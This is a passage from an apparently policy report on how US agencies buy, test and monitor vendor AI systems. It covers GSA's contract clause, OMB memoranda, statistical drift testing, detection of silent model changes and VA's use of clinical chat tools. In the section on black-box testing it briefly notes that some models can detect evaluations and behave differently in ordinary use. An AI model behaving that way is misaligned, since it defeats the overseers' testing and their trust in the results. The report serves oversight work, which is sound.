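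GSA launched its OneGov program in April 2025 to negotiate with technology companies on behalf of the whole government. It lists the benefits as clear prices, simpler purchasing, better cybersecurity protections and access to leading AI models. The list does not include a right to evaluate those models, though individual agreements may contain one. The program is still growing. Konkel (2026), in *(US)AI becomes GSA's first direct OneGov contract with a small business*, reported in October that a Maryland company called (US)AI, which is separate from GSA's USAi platform, would offer discounts on licences and pilots until 30 September 2028. A temporary discount makes it easy to start using a product, but the price can rise after staff have come to rely on it, which makes portability terms more important.

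Central buying can help agencies secure monitoring terms. A small agency has little chance of persuading a large AI company to accept the agency's testing terms, but GSA might succeed on behalf of all agencies. GSA got such terms for USAi, where the contracts limit vendors' access to employees' conversations and GSA tests the models itself. Agencies can also buy outside the usual federal procurement regulations. In July 2025 the Defense Department did this by signing "other transaction" agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. These agreements are more flexible than ordinary federal contracts but don't always include the same default oversight provisions, so officials have to decide which protections to write in.

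### OMB's memorandum on "unbiased" models

OMB's guidance M-26-04, issued on 11 December 2025, sets out what agencies must ask of every vendor that sells them a large language model. It carries out a July 2025 executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets two "Unbiased AI Principles" for federal models: they must be truthful when users seek facts, and they must be ideologically neutral.

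An agency must request at least four things from the vendor: the developer's acceptable use policy; a model, system or data card, which summarizes how the developer trained and tested its product and what risks it found; guidance for users; and a channel for reporting outputs that break the principles. If the planned use calls for more, the agency can ask OMB's longer list of questions, which covers the instructions the developer gives the model behind the scenes, the content filters, the methods and results of bias tests, and any changes a reseller has made.

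M-26-04 applies to older contracts sooner than M-25-22 does. It covers new orders as well as new solicitations, and agencies should amend existing contracts where practicable before exercising an option to extend them. OMB also advises agencies to make the requirements "material" to payment, which would help them end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation. The memorandum expires on 11 December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

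Hickok (2026) criticised M-26-04 in Lawfare for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts. The first criticism is fair of M-26-04 alone, since all four minimum items come from the vendor and none requires the agency to test anything. However, M-25-22's testing terms also apply, and agencies may use the vendor's disclosures more broadly when comparing offers if they say so in the solicitation. The second criticism is also fair, although M-26-04 goes further than M-25-22 on existing contracts. The main limitation of M-26-04 for monitoring is that OMB wants additional questions to focus on truthfulness and neutrality. An official who needs to know how often a model misreads a medical record must therefore rely on M-25-22.

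### GSA's clause for language models

The first draft of GSA's standard clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (6 March 2026), covered every kind of AI and gave agencies extensive access. An agency could test the system at any time with its own benchmarks, and the vendor had to supply tools for running them automatically. The benchmarks would belong to the government, so the vendor could not train on them. Before replacing a model, vendors also had to make a reasonable effort to let agencies try the new one alongside the old, for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 for a minor one.

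GSA had planned to put the clause into schedule contracts that spring but held it back when companies asked for more time to comment. Companies objected strongly to other parts of the draft, which gave the government a licence to use the AI for "any lawful Government purpose" and prohibited AI components made or controlled outside the United States. In June, GSA published a second draft that applied only to language models processing government data. According to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), this version narrowed the licence, replaced the ban on foreign components with a preference for American models, and stated that vendors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) adds that vendors would have had to give 30 days' notice of planned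 material changes.

Vendors still objected to parts of the revised clause. PSC (2026), a trade association for federal contractors, welcomed several of the changes but said that the duties vendors would have to pass on to developers of open-weight models (those whose weights anyone can download) were unworkable. It also asked for a phased start and a lighter compliance burden. Will (2026) reported in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the treatment of open-source AI and to the "unbiased AI principles".

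GSA issued the final clause at the end of September 2026, and it took effect on 19 October. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's purchasing regulations for a whole category of contracts, and it lasts until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that contracting officers may also add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to. GSA planned to add it to schedule contracts in an update on 6 November.

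The final clause settles several of the access problems for language models:

- The government may run automated assessments of bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors of its choosing.
- It may suspend use of the model at any time. The June draft had tied suspension to unresolved performance problems.
- The vendor must report within seven days any material change that makes outputs materially more biased or less truthful, weakens safeguards or degrades performance.
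- The clause overrides conflicting terms of service and other commercial agreements, as Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) explains.

The last of these matters most for purchases through schedules, because a vendor's standard licence can no longer override an agency's right to test. The seven-day notice is less useful than it sounds because it depends on the vendor noticing the harm, and the vendor will look at performance across its customers. An update could improve a model overall but make it worse at summarizing disability files. The vendor might not notice that decline, and only the agency's own tests would catch it.

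*AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026) argues that the clause is valuable because it combines notice of changes with access to the next model and tests run by the buyer, and recommends the same combination to private companies. This seems right, because an agency that knows a model will be withdrawn but can't try its replacement has to meet a deadline without evidence of how the replacement performs.

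The government's right to usage logs is less certain. The March draft counted logs among the outputs that belong to the government but excluded technical measurements such as processing times. The final definition of outputs also excludes "technical system-level generated information", and a vendor might put some logs in that category. An agency that wants to know how often caseworkers open the original file should ask for those records by name in its order.

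The clause also leaves out much of the riskiest AI, because it applies only to products in which a language model is a material feature, such as chatbots and agents. FEMA's damage model analysed images, and many law enforcement tools recognize faces or licence plates. For these, an agency has to write its own terms under M-25-22.

Some of the vendors' objections succeeded. The final clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and calls for reasonable efforts towards factual accuracy. It caps a vendor's liability for decommissioning a system after a termination for cause at 25% of the order, and it imposes duties on subcontractors only if they handle government data. Nvidia's Bruce Andrews had argued that "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship". The final clause keeps the government's right to run its own tests, which was in the March draft. *'Hallelujah'*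 (Will, 2026) reported relief among earlier critics in October, along with worries about how the clause would work in practice.

### Templates for cities

City governments have less bargaining power than GSA, and many have no lawyer who specializes in technology contracts. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies that the city of San José started in 2023, publishes documents that any agency can copy. Its AI FactSheet is a form on which a vendor describes the system's purpose, training data, performance and known limits. The coalition also offers a vendor agreement with standard AI terms that a city can attach to a purchase. (The European Union has model clauses of its own.)

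A completed fact sheet gives a city documentation, the fifth kind of access in the table. It records what the vendor knew, or was willing to write, when it filled in the sheet. The fact sheet is most useful if the contract makes it binding and requires the vendor to revise it after each version change. Otherwise, it may describe a model the city no longer uses.

Templates also work only if there is a purchase to attach them to. Nari Johnson and colleagues interviewed employees of seven cities for *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (2025) and found that cities often acquire AI outside the conventional procurement process. The official who sends out the fact sheets may never hear about a free trial or a new feature in existing software. Federal agencies that received AI they hadn't asked for had the same problem, and a better form won't solve it unless someone also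 checks free offers and software updates.

### Why vendors limit access

Vendors have real reasons to refuse some requests, and a contract can often meet the concern without giving up the monitoring.

Vendors that refuse access most often cite trade secrets. A developer may have spent heavily on its model, and someone who obtained the weights could copy it. But an agency can measure how often a system is wrong without the weights, and OMB already advises agencies not to demand them where practicable. Training methods and test results are a harder case, because an agency may need some of them for its impact assessment. For these, GSA's March draft required vendors to provide existing documentation under confidentiality protections. The agency would see the material but generally could not publish it, so people affected by a decision would learn less than officials.

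A vendor may also fear that access will weaken security. A detailed description of its content filters could help an attacker bypass them, and each additional account has to be protected. Officials can usually test through the same interface that employees use, with a limited number of authorized testers. For products that can run on an agency's own machines, OMB suggests considering a test environment inside the agency's network, where the vendor doesn't have to open its systems.

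Testing also costs money, because each test question uses computing power and running an old model alongside its replacement uses more. An agency can make the cost predictable by stating in the solicitation how many tests it will run, how often, and how long it wants both versions to run. Vendors can then include the work in their prices while they are still competing. If the agency pays by use, as GSA does on USAi, it pays for the test questions itself, so the vendor has less reason to object to them.

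Vendors are also responsible for other customers' data. Their logs may mix records from many organizations, and their training data may contain personal information that they can't lawfully share. An agency usually needs only the records of its own use, which a vendor can separate easily if it designed the service to do so. GSA's March draft would have required vendors to keep government data logically separate from other customers' data. Instead of sharing the training data, a vendor can summarize which places, periods and groups of people the data cover. The agency can't verify the summary, but it can choose test cases from the groups that the summary leaves out.

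## Testing a vendor's model from outside

An agency with the right to test a vendor's system usually still can't see the model. Under the rules on testing before deployment in OMB's M-25-21, an agency without access to the source code, models or data "must use alternative test methodologies". OMB's two examples are to query the AI service and observe the outputs, or to give the vendor evaluation data and obtain the results. Both are black-box testing, which judges a system only by its inputs and outputs.

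OMB wrote this rule for testing before launch, but it also weakens the argument that testing a model in use is not "feasible" when the agency cannot inspect it. The agency had to test the same model under the same limits before launch. Sending the same questions through the same service a year later is normally just as feasible, unless the agency has lost the staff who ran the test or its contract no longer allows testing.

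### What the two methods can show

Officials who query the service themselves choose the questions and see every answer. They can measure accuracy on cases with known answers. They can also change one irrelevant detail in a case, such as the claimant's name, and check whether the result changes.

Agencies can't learn from outside testing why a system fails or how it handles cases unlike those they tried. Rare errors are also hard to rule out. If a system makes no mistakes on 500 cases, its true error rate could still be about 0.6% (the usual rule of thumb is three divided by the number of cases). That would be 1,200 errors a year for an agency that processes 200,000 claims annually.

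The results also apply only to the set-up that officials tested. A test account may connect to a different version of the model, or lack the hidden instructions and content filters in the product that employees use, so testing through the employees' own product is safer. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), the NIST report on its 2025 workshops, notes that some models can detect an evaluation, so they may behave differently in ordinary use. Test questions that look like ordinary work reduce this risk.

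Giving the test data to the vendor suits AI that runs automatically inside a larger product, where employees have no easy way to enter test cases. It also suits agencies with nobody to run hundreds of queries. But the vendor then controls the test. It could use a newer version than the agency has, adjust the settings, or run the test several times and report the best score, and the agency would see only that score.

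When a vendor runs its model on an agency's held-out cases, the agency can send the questions without the answers and score the outputs itself. It can ask for every individual output, with the date and model version. It can then run a random sample of the same cases, perhaps 50 out of 500, through the live service and check whether the outputs broadly match. After that, the agency should stop treating the cases as held out, because the vendor has them.

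### Why the test data should be secret and realistic

In M-25-21, OMB encourages agencies to check purchased AI for overfitting to known test data. OMB explains that a model trained on test data may learn spurious correlations that make it look accurate in tests but perform worse in real use. Suppose a vendor tunes a tool for summarizing medical files on an agency's test files, many of which come from a clinic for diabetics. The tool could score well by adding diabetes to every summary from that clinic. This can happen without cheating if the vendor uses all its customers' questions, including the test questions, to improve its product.

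Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the test is unrealistic. For example, a secret test of FEMA's damage-assessment model that used only images from the regions in the model's training data would have missed the errors that staff expected in other regions. In M-25-22, OMB applies the same reasoning before purchase by asking agencies to seek demonstrations in conditions close to real use, including the characteristics of their own networks.

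*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) argues more broadly that static benchmarks (fixed sets of public test questions), internal demonstrations and short-term tests reveal little about real-world performance, and that the law should require ongoing evaluation instead. A good result at the time of purchase therefore gives an agency little evidence of how the system is performing two years later.

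### Building the test and recording a baseline

No universal tests for AI exist, NIST officials told GAO, so an agency has to build its own for most tasks. It can build these tests from its closed cases. A random sample of recent ones will resemble the current workload, and the agency can add more cases from small groups of claimants and from types of file that staff find difficult.

Finding the correct answers is harder. Rao and colleagues list the shortage of reliable reference answers as a barrier to monitoring, and cite research showing that such answers are often late, expensive or unavailable once a system is in use. If an agency uses its past decisions as the answers, it measures how often the AI agrees with its staff, including when they were wrong. A better method is to have two experienced employees judge each case independently and a third settle their disagreements. In some fields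 even this won't work, because nobody knows the right answer for a case such as a suspected fraud that the agency never investigated.

Someone must also score the outputs, which is quick for a yes-or-no answer and slow for a page of text. At ten minutes each, 500 summaries take about 83 hours. Another AI model can do the scoring much faster, and participants in NIST's workshops asked how human and AI graders should work together. One reasonable arrangement is for staff to check a sample of the AI grader's scores and for the agency to keep using the same version of the grader, because a change in the grader may look like a change in the system under test.

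The agency should record a baseline before launch, or as soon as it can afterwards. It should keep every individual answer, the total score, the date, the settings, the instructions given to the model, and the version if the vendor discloses it. It should also decide in advance how large a drop in accuracy would require a response. Workshop participants asked for such thresholds, which are much easier to agree on before a bad result.

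A baseline needs several runs, because a generative model can answer the same question differently each time. One workshop participant called measuring this uncertainty "extremely important and underappreciated, in fact, ignored". Suppose five runs of a 500-case test give between 467 and 472 correct answers. A later score of 450 would be cause for alarm, but 466 would not. Officials should not count the five runs as 2,500 cases, because repeating a question gives no information about cases outside the test.

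The agency then repeats the test on a schedule (quarterly or twice a year, if it follows OMB's suggestion) and after every version change it learns about. It should also repeat the test when its own staff rewrite the model's instructions, because this can change the answers as much as an update can.

A fixed test set detects changes in the system but not in the agency's work. If claimants start sending in a new kind of medical record, the test will still use last year's records, so its score will stay the same while accuracy on real claims falls. The agency can replace perhaps a fifth of the cases each year, running the old and new sets side by side once to keep scores comparable. It also needs to sample live outputs.

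### An example with 500 cases

Suppose the benefits agency with the summarizing tool has a test set of 500 medical files. A summary counts as right if it includes every fact that experienced staff marked as essential. Before an update, the tool gets 470 summaries right. After the update, 30 of those are wrong, and 12 that used to be wrong are right.

| | Right after update | Wrong after update | Total |
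|---|---|---|---|
| **Right before update** | 440 | 30 | 470 |
| **Wrong before update** | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| **Total** | 452 | 48 | 500 |

Accuracy has fallen from 94.0% to 90.4%, which means the number of faulty summaries has risen by 60%, from 30 to 48.

To see whether chance could explain the fall, the agency can use McNemar's test, which compares two sets of results on the same cases. The 458 files on which the tool did equally well or badly both times say nothing about which version is better, so the test ignores them. That leaves the 42 files whose result changed. If the two versions were equally accurate, a changed file would be as likely to get better as to get worse, and the agency would expect about 21 of each. It has 30 and 12 instead. The test statistic is the square of the difference divided by the sum:

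(30 − 12)² / (30 + 12) = 18² / 42 ≈ 7.7

If nothing had changed, the statistic would exceed 3.84 about one time in 20 and 6.63 about one time in 100. It would reach 7.7 only about one time in 180, so chance is an unlikely cause. Random variation between runs doesn't change this, because it should make about as many summaries better as worse.

The agency can do this calculation only if it kept the individual answers. With just the two totals, it would have to treat them as results from two unrelated sets of files, and the equivalent statistic would be about 4.5, which is much weaker evidence. The test also has to be large enough. If the agency had used 100 files and found six new errors and two corrections, accuracy would have fallen from 94% to 90%, but the statistic would be only 2.0, too low for officials to tell whether the decline was real.

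Breaking the results down by type of file can show where the problem is. Suppose 100 of the 500 files contain handwritten notes. The tool got 94 of these right before the update, but then 16 became wrong and two became right, so accuracy fell to 80%. On the other 400 files, 14 became wrong and ten became right, so accuracy fell only from 94% to 93%. The statistic is 10.9 for the handwritten files and 0.7 for the rest. Handwritten files are a fifth of the sample but account for 14 of the 18 correct results lost overall, so the update mostly harms claimants whose clinics still write notes by hand.

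An agency can do the same breakdown by language, region, age or disability, but small groups give uncertain results. If the tool gets 18 out of 20 files right for one group, its true accuracy for that group could be from about 70% to 97%. Adding extra cases from small groups when building the test narrows this range. Checking many groups also produces false alarms. An agency that checks ten groups every quarter makes 40 comparisons a year, and at the one-in-20 threshold it should expect about two alarms even if nothing has changed. It can use a stricter threshold, or confirm an alarm on fresh cases before confronting the vendor.

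McNemar's test does not prove that the update caused the decline, because staff may have reworded the tool's instructions in the same week. If the vendor still offers the old version, retesting that version would probably show whether the update was the cause.

### Changes the vendor doesn't announce

An agency that tests twice a year could use a changed model for almost six months before noticing. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence on how often companies change language models without telling customers. For more than four months, the researchers sent an hourly request to each of 189 models that ten companies offered over the internet.

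A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, and before each one it calculates a probability for every possible next token. Some services return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text. The researchers sent each model the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these numbers. The numbers vary slightly between identical requests, partly because the company's computers process each request together with other customers' requests and may send it to different hardware. The researchers therefore averaged each token's numbers over 24 requests, did the same for the next 24, and measured how far apart the two sets of averages were. They treated a sudden jump far outside a model's usual variation as a suspected change.

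They found 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten companies. There were none among OpenAI's 19 models and two among the four on Microsoft's Azure service. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models. A company that runs an open-weight model for customers can alter it, or change the software and hardware it runs on, although customers might expect these models to be the most stable because the weights are public.

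These changes are suspected because nobody outside the companies could confirm them. When the researchers asked some of the companies, Lambda and Nebius would not share details, though Nebius said it made changes regularly, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply. The researchers may have missed smaller changes because they set a high bar for counting one. The results for any one company rest on few models, and they do not show how often vendors change the versions they sell to governments.

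Chauvin and colleagues also tested the method on five small open models that they had altered in 58 ways each. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.915 at telling altered models from originals, compared with 0.878 for repeatedly asking 100 algebra questions from a standard benchmark. At OpenAI's GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost about $0.14 a year with the new method and $332 with the algebra questions.

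Most agencies could still afford to run the algebra questions. Chauvin and colleagues mention a public project, DailyBench, that tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Although that is a lot for a volunteer, a federal department could easily pay it. The expensive part of testing is scoring by staff, so computing costs are a poor reason for an agency not to run frequent automatic checks.

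The method can't tell a new model from new hardware, or a harmful change from a harmless one. It needs a service that returns the probabilities, and only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, did so. A vendor could also learn to recognize the monitoring requests and treat them differently. Even so, the method would make a good alarm for an agency with suitable access, which could run the cheap check every hour and its full test when the check detects a change.

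*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a way to detect changes in a model from the text of its answers, without needing probabilities. The method searches for questions on which the model is almost evenly split between two answers, because even a slight change to the model then shifts how often it gives each one. It costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best text-only method. An agency that buys through a reseller also needs to know whether it is getting the model it paid for, and *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a cheap test for that.

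Other kinds of AI service change too. A 2022 study by Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, cited by Chauvin and colleagues, found significant shifts in a third of the machine-learning services it tested, before language models were in wide use. An agency can check a system that recognizes faces or licence plates by sending it the same images every week and comparing the answers, since the probability method doesn't work on such systems.

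A product can also change while its model stays the same. Three times in 2025, users of Grok on the social network X received a version with altered hidden instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two of the incidents on rogue employees and one on a bad update. A contract that requires notice only of a new model might not cover a change like this, and a vendor couldn't give notice of a change that an employee made without permission, so the agency would find out only by testing.

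### Testing on behalf of many agencies

Much of this work is the same from one agency to the next, so there is a good case for doing some of it centrally, as GSA does on USAi, its platform for chat models. GSA officials told GAO that they run a set of performance tests on leading models and track the results over time, partly to see whether a new version improves enough to justify its price, which is often much higher. They also test models for reliability before awarding multi-year contracts for the platform.

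Agencies can see some of the test results. David Shive, GSA's chief information officer, said at a FedScoop event that GSA's USAi platform allows direct comparisons between models, measures their biases and shows agencies the scores. According to GSA's launch announcement, the platform also has dashboards and usage statistics and lets agencies try models before deciding what to buy.

NIST's *CAISI signs MOU with GSA to boost AI evaluation science* (2026) announced in March that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had agreed with GSA to develop ways to evaluate models in employees' real work on USAi. The two agencies also plan guidelines for testing before deployment and tools for agencies to measure performance afterwards. The tools would be the most useful part for monitoring, because Rao and colleagues, in a CAISI report, found no trusted standards for monitoring methods.

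CAISI also tests models itself. In 2026 it evaluated two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, according to NIST's website. Testers can download such models and run their own copies, which the developer can't alter. This work needs specialists, and few agencies could do it alone.

However, central tests can't replace an agency's own. They can show that a new model is more truthful in general, or that it costs twice as much for little benefit, but not whether it leaves diagnoses out of disability files. GSA officials told GAO that high-impact uses need additional testing and continued monitoring. USAi also covers only generative models, so it doesn't help an agency that buys a tool for detecting fraud or matching faces. It would make sense for GSA to test what all agencies need to know about a model and for each agency to test the model on its own cases.

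### What vendor-supplied evidence is worth

Vendors offer their own evidence, and agencies with few testers will be tempted to rely on it. The most common kind is the model or system card, which agencies must request when they buy a language model. Fox Rothschild's *New OMB Memo Imposes Detailed New Disclosure Requirement on Government Contractors* (2025) notes that the cards include benchmark scores. Mondaq's *In Bid to Ban Woke AI, White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* lists extra items an agency can request, including data on red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad outputs.

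A model card usually describes the developer's model at release, but the agency may be using that model months later, inside another company's product and with different instructions. The developer also chooses which results to include, and the model may have been trained on benchmark questions, since many are public. So a high score is weak evidence that the system will work for the agency. A weakness the developer admits is much stronger evidence, because the developer had a reason to leave it out. If a card mentions poor results on handwriting, the agency should put more handwritten files in its test.

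A vendor can see failures across all its customers, so its monitoring may find a rare fault long before any one agency does. But the vendor also decides which faults to report. A test the vendor runs on the agency's own cases is more useful than its monitoring reports, provided the agency can check the results.

The government's experience with cloud computing suggests caution about trusting outside firms' assessments of AI systems. FedRAMP, a program within GSA, reviews the security of cloud services so that agencies don't each have to. It relies partly on outside assessors, and ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, found that the companies under assessment choose and pay them. FedRAMP recognized the conflict of interest and encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence anything they were unwilling to put in their official reports.

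In 2020, two firms that Microsoft had hired, Coalfire and Kratos, assessed GCC High, a Microsoft cloud service for sensitive government data. According to a former FedRAMP reviewer, both admitted that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed. FedRAMP reviewers also spent years asking Microsoft for diagrams of how the service encrypted data, and never got the detail they wanted. FedRAMP authorized the service anyway in late 2024, largely because agencies were already using it. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had provided comprehensive documentation, and Kratos stood by its official assessment.

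In *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, the ProPublica reporter Dudley (2026) argues that the government risks repeating these mistakes with AI. Who paid the assessors was only part of the problem in the GCC High case. They also depended on Microsoft for information, as a firm paid by the government would have. By the time reviewers reached a verdict, so many agencies used the service that refusing it would have been very disruptive. An agency whose staff have come to rely on an AI system could end up in the same position, so it has reason to finish testing while it can still easily stop using the system. FedRAMP authorization covers only security, so it is not evidence that an AI system gives accurate answers.

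An agency that receives an outside assessment should ask who chose and paid the assessor, which version the assessor examined, what the vendor refused to show, and whether the assessor could report to the agency directly. If the vendor can't answer, the agency should give the assessment no more weight than a test the vendor ran itself.

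## Watching the system in daily use

A test set shows only how a system handles cases the agency chose, so officials have to watch the system in use to learn how it handles current work. They can do much of this without the vendor's help. Employees read the outputs and correct some of them, the people affected complain, and the agency's own records eventually show the outcomes of many cases.

### Six signals on the agency's side

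| Signal | What it catches | What it misses | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs the agency keeps itself | Who uses the tool, how often, and sudden changes in the length or type of output | Whether the output was right | Hours or days |
| Sampled outputs that staff check | Errors on real work, including those nobody noticed | Rare errors and small changes | Weeks or months |
| Overrides and corrections | Errors that employees notice as they work | Errors they accept | Days or weeks |
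| Incident reports | Serious harm and near misses that someone connects with the AI | Harm that nobody traces to the AI | Days for one event, months for a pattern |
| Complaints and appeals | Errors that hurt someone who knows about them and objects | Errors in a person's favour, and people who don't object | Months |
| Later outcomes | Predictions that turned out wrong, and slow drift | Cases whose outcome the agency never learns | At least as long as the prediction covers |

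Overrides are the easiest of these signals to collect. If a tool drafts text, the agency can save each draft and compare it with the version the employee files. If employees go from correcting 10% of drafts to 4%, either the tool has improved or they have stopped reading closely. To find out which, someone else has to check a sample of the drafts.

Incident reports depend on employees having a place to record a fault and a reason to do so. FEMA staff noticed where the damage-assessment model went wrong but did not record the errors.

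Each appeal the agency loses gives it a corrected answer, but appeals come only from people who were worse off, knew it and had the time to object. They therefore miss errors in people's favour, such as overpayments. Complaints can also come after the harm is done. In *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*, Wilding and Booth describe a man whom British police arrested for a burglary in a city he had never visited, after face-matching software confused him with someone else.

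The best evidence on whether predictions are accurate is what later happens, but agencies can be slow to look at it. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that Veterans Affairs built itself. The score estimates which of more than five million patients will be hospitalized or die within 90 days, and marks the top tenth as high-risk. Of the patients marked at the end of 2016, 18.3% were hospitalized or died within that time, compared with 14.3% of those marked at the end of 2020. The researchers estimate that the decline in performance produced 18,288 more false alarms. The outcomes were known by the spring of 2021, but the study came out in August 2025.

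Much of that decline can be explained by a fall in the share of all patients who went into hospital or died, from 3.8% to 3.0%, rather than by the score getting worse at ranking patients. When fewer patients have these outcomes, a score that always marks a tenth of patients will mark more people who stay well. If the score had caught the same proportion of the patients who went into hospital or died as in 2016, and raised false alarms at the same rate among the rest, the 18.3% would still have fallen to about 15%. Outcome data can therefore show that a system has become less useful without showing that the system itself is at fault.

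### How many outputs to check

Suppose the benefits agency with the summarizing tool has experienced staff check 100 summaries, chosen at random, against the original files. They find serious errors in five. The best estimate of the error rate is 5%, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 11%. This range is a 95% Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions. With p as the observed rate, n as the number checked and z = 1.96, it is:

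(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

= (0.069 ± 0.047) / 1.038

The agency can't tell from this sample whether the tool is excellent or wrong on one summary in nine.

Noticing a change takes more work. Suppose the agency knows from long experience that the rate is 5%, and wants to detect a rise to 8%. It accepts a one-in-20 chance of a false alarm (a two-sided 5% test) and wants an 80% chance of noticing a real rise. The number of summaries it needs is:

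(1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.84 × √(0.08 × 0.92))² / (0.08 − 0.05)² ≈ 477

Reviewing about 480 summaries at six minutes each takes 48 staff-hours. The agency would expect 24 errors at the old error rate and should raise an alarm if it finds 34 or more.

One employee spending four hours a week on this would finish in 12 weeks. If the agency handles 200,000 claims a year, the tool would produce nearly 1,400 extra faulty summaries in that time. A bigger change can be detected sooner, with only about 185 summaries needed for a rise from 5% to 10%. But if the 5% is an estimate from a sample, detecting the smaller rise takes about 1,060 summaries from before the change and another 1,060 from after it.

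Given these numbers, sampling should not be an agency's only signal. Rerunning a fixed test set is better for detecting a version change, though sampling is better for detecting a change in the claims. An agency with only a few hours a week can sample more heavily from files where it expects trouble, such as those with handwritten notes, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall rate.

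Staff need to be able to tell which outputs came from the AI so they can sample them. Veterans Affairs could not tell which medical notes were AI-generated.

### Veterans Affairs and its chat tools

Veterans Affairs gives its employees two general-purpose chat tools that they may use with patient information. VA GPT is the department's own, and Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat is a commercial product. A clinician pastes in a transcript or part of a record with an instruction, known as a prompt, and the tool writes a draft that the clinician can copy into the patient's record.

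The department's Office of Inspector General (VA OIG) opened a national review of this practice in October 2025. The inspectors read policies, internal messages and meeting minutes, interviewed leaders of the health service and the IT office, looked at prompts employees had shared, and searched the department's safety reports. They used Copilot Chat themselves to review some of the evidence, and say they checked its output against the originals. They did not measure how often the two tools make mistakes in the department's clinics.

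*Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, a short memorandum from January 2026, warned that the Veterans Health Administration (VHA), the health service of the US Department of Veterans Affairs, had no formal way to identify, track or resolve risks from generative AI. It was published before the final report because the finding was considered too urgent to wait. Two small teams were running VHA's generative AI work through an informal collaboration, and neither had coordinated with the National Center for Patient Safety, VHA's safety office, before clinicians got the tools.

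The full report, *Review of Generative Artificial Intelligence Chat Tools for Clinical Use*, followed in June. The inspectors found no way to measure how widely staff used the tools for clinical work. The closest substitute was activity on two online discussion sites about AI, which had 10,997 and 4,835 active users over 90 days. Some news outlets reported that more than 15,000 staff were using the chat tools. Bureaucracy Times' *The VA Said Its Chatbots Were Like Search Engines* (2026), a blog post, suggests that they got this figure by adding the two sites' user counts, which would count people who read discussions about AI rather than people who used the tools to treat patients.

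Better evidence came from an app that two employees had built for sharing prompts. It held 135, and the inspectors judged 79 of them to be clinical:

- 56 drafted clinical notes
- 17 summarized a patient's care
- 6 had some other clinical purpose

The 79 shared items show that clinicians were using general chat tools to write medical records. Because employees chose what to share, the items can't show how often clinicians use the tools or how many patients this affects. Nobody in the department was centrally reviewing the prompts or the tools' output.

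The department also couldn't find the resulting notes, because it had no label for text written with AI. If a fault came to light, nobody could search the records for other patients it had affected. The safety reporting system it shares with the Defense Department receives about 180,000 reports a year and had no category for AI. The inspectors searched it for any mention of AI and found none.

That result provides almost no evidence of safety. If a chat tool left an allergy out of a note and the patient got the wrong drug, a safety manager would probably record a medication error and might never learn that the tool had written the note. The safety office's lead on AI told the inspectors, "We don't have the best answer yet." The office had asked in 2025 for AI to be added to the system's list of causes but had not received a decision.

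VA OIG cited an outside study of AI-written clinical documentation to show what errors might be going unnoticed. The study found invented content at a rate of 1.5%, and 44% of those errors were major, meaning they could have affected diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. The tool also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences, and 17% of those omissions were major. Rates in VA clinics could be higher or lower because they depend on the model and on how clinicians word their prompts.

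#### Why the scribe counted and the chat tools did not

The department was also piloting Ambient AI Scribe, which listens to a patient's visit and drafts the note. It classed the scribe as high-impact, so the seven minimum practices applied. It did not class either chat tool as high-impact, although most of the shared clinical prompts did much the same job as the scribe.

Officials reasoned that the chat tools were like search engines and that the person using a tool was responsible for the result. One leader said the aim was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors agreed that this fits OMB's instruction to remove unnecessary bureaucracy, but pointed out that the same memorandum calls for safeguards in proportion to risk. They also rejected the comparison with search engines, because a search engine finds existing pages, while these tools write new text.

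The inspectors have the better argument. OMB's label applies to individual uses, so the department could have classed "drafting clinical notes with a chat tool" as high-impact even though, as officials rightly said, a general chat tool isn't a medical product. It could have left the other uses alone, since applying all seven practices to every email the tool drafts would be wasteful. The department also didn't publish a reason for leaving out the clinical use. Nextgov/FCW's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* reports that the department's 2025 inventory listed no uses under "presumed high-impact but determined not high-impact".

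#### Recommendations and reply

VA OIG made three recommendations to the head of the health service:

1. Define which clinical uses of general chat tools are permissible, who oversees them and how to reduce the risks.
2. Evaluate whether the safeguards for tools like the scribe should also apply to chat tools in clinical use.
3. Build the monitoring of AI risks into existing patient safety programs, and train staff to recognize and report AI-related events.

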